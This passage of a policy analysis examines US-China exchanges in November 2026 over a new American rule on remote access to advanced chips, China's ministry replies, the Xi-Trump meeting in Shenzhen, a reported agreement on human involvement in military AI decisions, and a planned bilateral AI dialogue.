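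In March, Yao Xu and Li Chenyao of Fudan had called the United States a "gatekeeper" of the world's computing power, relying partly on a draft rule that Washington had already withdrawn. The November rule is better evidence for their claim. A Malaysian company now needs an American license to buy Nvidia chips for a data center, while a qualifying American competitor in the same industrial park does not. In the July report, analysts at the Shanghai University of International Business and Economics had anticipated part of this and advised companies to prepare for limits on cloud services.

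Jensen Huang, the industry's best-known opponent of chip controls, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 after admitting an affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Stanciuc reports that calls for tighter controls then grew. Beijing has denied that the woman was a spy, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026). The scandal probably did not cause the rule, since officials can hardly have written one so complicated in the four days after he resigned, but it may have made the rule easier to issue.

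Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H200 under license. Bessent said on November 20 that it remained the best chip they could get and that Chinese customers had ordered few, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed the low orders to China's effort to build its own chips, and he thought China was "probably many years behind" in that effort.

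Another reason may be that companies that could rent Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia had less need to buy its second-best ones at home. If H200 orders rise once the rule ends those rentals, that would suggest Chinese buyers were short of computing power and had been getting it abroad. If orders stay low, Beijing's preference for domestic chips is probably the stronger reason.

### Two replies on November 17

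China's foreign and commerce ministries both responded on November 17. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports the foreign ministry's response, and Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports the commerce ministry's. Four weeks earlier, the commerce ministry had protested against the American order removing Chinese AI from federal agencies, in a statement carried by Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The October statement is useful for comparing tone because the same ministry issued it under the same agreement on AI talks.

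| | Commerce ministry, October 20 | Foreign ministry, November 17 | Commerce ministry, November 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main charge | Suppressing Chinese companies | "Economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction | Interfering in trade between Chinese and other companies |
| Demand | "Immediately correct its wrong practices" | None reported | "Return to the right track" of consultation |
| Threat | "All necessary measures" | "Necessary steps" | "Countermeasures" if Washington persists |
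| What China will protect | Rights and interests of the country and its companies | "Legitimate rights and interests" | "National sovereignty, security and development interests" |
| AI dialogue | Asks Washington to use it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The official Chinese replies in November mostly reused old language. The commerce ministry had also called Biden's December 2024 chip package a typical act of "economic coercion". Both November replies came from ordinary spokespersons, and neither contains "hegemonism" or "bullying" in these English reports. Judging by the wording, the rule did not provoke a new level of official anger, even though it closed off a major legal source of the chips that Chinese developers most wanted.

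The commerce ministry softened its demand from October but strengthened its threat. In October it had told Washington to correct itself immediately, and now it asked Washington to return to consultation. But it threatened "countermeasures", which is more definite than the earlier "necessary measures", and spoke of defending the state's sovereignty and security instead of rights and interests.

Read literally, the ministry's condition was met two days later, when the rule took effect. Neither Xinhua's report of the summit nor Reuters' account of Bessent's interview mentions any Chinese countermeasure. Beijing had good reason to wait, because the tariff truce lasts only until January 10, 2027, and Xi and Trump expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A threat it has not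 yet carried out may give China more leverage in those negotiations than a new restriction on minerals would. But Beijing retaliated about five weeks after the friendly summit in May, so a week without retaliation in November does not prove that the threat was empty.

The charge of long-arm jurisdiction is well founded, because the rule can apply to a sale between two companies in Brazil, depending on who owns the buyer. The ministries could have made a stronger case by citing the exemption for American companies, which neither is reported to have mentioned. The exemption is the clearest sign that Washington is favoring its own firms as well as protecting a technology. The ministries may have wanted to keep attention on the harm to China, and they may have responded before anyone had studied the full text.

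Both ministries also made a weaker charge, that the rule went against what the two sides, or their leaders, had agreed. The published AI passages of the September agreement do not mention chips, and Beijing has not pointed to any promise that Washington broke. Beijing made the same argument about the Geneva trade truce in May 2025. It sees each new chip rule as bad faith because it treats a summit as a general undertaking not to make things worse. Washington treats a summit as a list of specific commitments, so it sees the rules as routine.

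In October the commerce ministry had asked Washington to "make good use of" the AI dialogue. It had also objected to recent American sanctions on Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets, so the dispute had already moved beyond the threats of July. A month later, with a session of the dialogue due within two weeks, the ministry asked only for consultation in general and did not mention the dialogue. It may have wanted to keep the AI talks separate from the dispute over chips. That would be consistent with May, when Guo Jiakun answered questions about the two subjects separately. The omission may also mean nothing, since both replies were short.

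The Global Times printed the commerce ministry's reply without adding commentary. It had added hostile commentary to a similar statement in January 2025 and had mocked the DeepSeek order a month before the reply. Other state media may have been harsher about the November rule, but the Global Times seldom misses a chance for such criticism, so its restraint two days before the summit was probably deliberate.

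### One sentence from Xi

Xi was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen when he spoke to its business summit on November 18. He called on the region's economies to coordinate more closely on AI and the digital economy, and Stan quotes him on the many large AI models and "unicorn" companies that had emerged. The forum would have been a convenient place to complain about the chip rule, since Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are members, but Stan reports no such complaint.

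Xi then received Trump with unusual warmth. Ng reports that Xi met him at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The two men talked for about an hour the next day. American officials had told CNBC beforehand that the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement and that Trump did not plan to raise Nvidia. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that both sides might begin with something easy to build trust.

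The Chinese readout, published by Xinhua as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi said the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The sentence comes after mentions of drugs, illegal migration and telecom fraud, and directly before the mention of Taiwan.

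He had said more at the White House in September. The Shenzhen readout omits his call for the two countries not to guard against each other, although the new rule had given him more reason to make it. "Coordination" goes slightly further than the "dialogue" he asked for in September, because it implies that the two governments would act together rather than only exchange views. But the readout mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel.

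The Chinese readout does not mention chips. The closest it comes is Xi's request that the two sides "address each other's concerns" on the economy and trade, which could cover chips, soybeans or tariffs. Xi may have raised chips anyway, since Chinese readouts are selective, but the omission shows what Beijing wanted people to take from the meeting. The ministries had put the objection on record two days earlier, so Xi did not have to risk spoiling the summit by repeating it.

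This division of labor lets China oppose a rule firmly without putting the relationship between the leaders at risk. But if Washington learns that new chip controls bring a statement from a spokesperson and then an embrace at the airport, it has little reason to hold back the next ones. Beijing presumably judged that keeping the tariff truce and being seen to manage the relationship well as APEC's host were worth that risk.

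According to the readout, the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The readout gives no details of the plan. AI would be a natural subject, and a plan with dates would give the AI talks some protection if another dispute broke out.

### Trump on regulation

Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulating AI could hamper innovation, and contrasts this with Xi's call for human control. The Chinese readout includes no remarks by Trump about AI. Xinhua had quoted him in September as agreeing that dialogue on AI was important, so the omission may reflect a disagreement that Beijing preferred not to publish.

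The two leaders' positions are closer than they appear. In the readout, Xi asks for communication and coordination but proposes no law, inspection or international body. A government can agree that humans should control AI and still leave the matter to its companies, which is roughly what Trump does. Trump's position does rule out the "globally applicable rules and standards" that Foreign Minister Wang Yi had asked for in October, but Xi did not repeat that request to Trump, at least in public.

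Trump's remarks still did more to support China's claim to be the responsible power than anything in the readout. A minister from a country with no AI industry of its own had heard Xi speak of human control and Trump warn against regulation in the same city and the same week, a comparison that favors Beijing without requiring it to do anything.

### The reported agreement on military AI

The most important AI news from Shenzhen was Bessent's statement to CNBC on November 20, after he had returned home, that Xi and Trump had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the trip's major achievements. The 2024 Lima agreement covered only nuclear weapons, so an agreement that also covered conventional forces would go much further.

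How much further depends on which of Bessent's phrases one uses. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he spoke of not letting AI be autonomous "for major military actions", and later he said that "no major military operation should be launched" without a human. If an officer approves an air campaign and an AI system then picks every target, the last version allows it because a person was involved in the launch, but the first might not. Bessent did not explain how either government could check what the other's weapons do, which is hard with software even when both sides cooperate.

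The Chinese readout does not report a military agreement. Its phrase about human control is broad enough to include weapons, and the two governments may be describing the same exchange, with Bessent being more specific than Xinhua. It is still unclear whether any Chinese official has confirmed Bessent's version.

Beijing confirmed Bessent's announcement of AI talks in May, but it did not confirm the White House's claim in September that Xi had accepted the name "super intelligence". The military claim matters more than a name, so it deserves at least as much caution until Beijing publishes something. It is plausible that Trump or Xi stated the principle, the other did not object, and Bessent reported this as an agreement.

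China would have reason to accept such a principle, since it matches what Xi already says and, without inspections, would require little of China. It would also have reason to keep its acceptance quiet, because a published promise could later limit what the Chinese military builds. Chinese experts may doubt the American promise, since Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo had already written about the US Defense Department's quarrel with Anthropic over autonomous weapons.

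Bessent said that competition in AI would not affect the military agreement. In the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and he looked forward to remote access to chips being "curtailed". China's commerce ministry, however, saw a conflict between the chip rule and the leaders' understandings.

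### The dialogue round due in November

The two governments had promised another exchange on AI for November. In early October, Yuyuan Tantian, the social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, published a preview, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What China and the US will discuss in November's AI dialogue"). Someone connected with the Chinese negotiating team told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in the next round. The account then set out three subjects:

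1. A common way of classifying AI risks. The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behavior amount to a serious loss of control.
2. Rules for reporting incidents, including which ones to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government fails to report.
3. A wider setting for AI governance, in which China takes a full part and more countries are heard.

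The first two would fill the largest gaps in the September agreement, which left "incident" undefined. The account sensibly argues that nobody can learn how the risks are changing without a record of cases, which has to be built from reports. Its demand for consequences when a government fails to report is more ambitious than anything either side has announced. It is unclear how much of the list came from the negotiators and how much from the account itself, but a state-affiliated outlet would be unlikely to publish it if Beijing wanted the channel to stay vague.

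The third subject was likely to meet resistance, because Kratsios had already said that the dialogue must not drift toward global governance. Yuyuan Tantian also reported that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, had suggested that California could go first while Washington moved slowly, and could build trust and a framework that others might adopt. The idea has some practical appeal because California has most of the leading American laboratories. But the Trump administration has tried to restrain state AI laws, and it would hardly welcome a separate arrangement between a state and China.

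Bessent's November 10 list, like the Chinese one, included incidents, but it added testing before release. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri also looked at this stage, writing in Caixin on November 24 that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system. A shared minimum for such testing would be easier to check than a promise about human control, because whether a developer ran a test is a yes-or-no question.

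A caption to Abiri's article still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November, with less than a week of the month remaining. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place, and neither government is known to have announced that it did. A new US-China Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on November 13, and China's commerce ministry did not announce it until November 19, so a few days without an announcement would not mean that no AI session had happened. The governments might also count the discussion in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, although two presidents with a full agenda could not have settled the definition of an AI incident in an hour.
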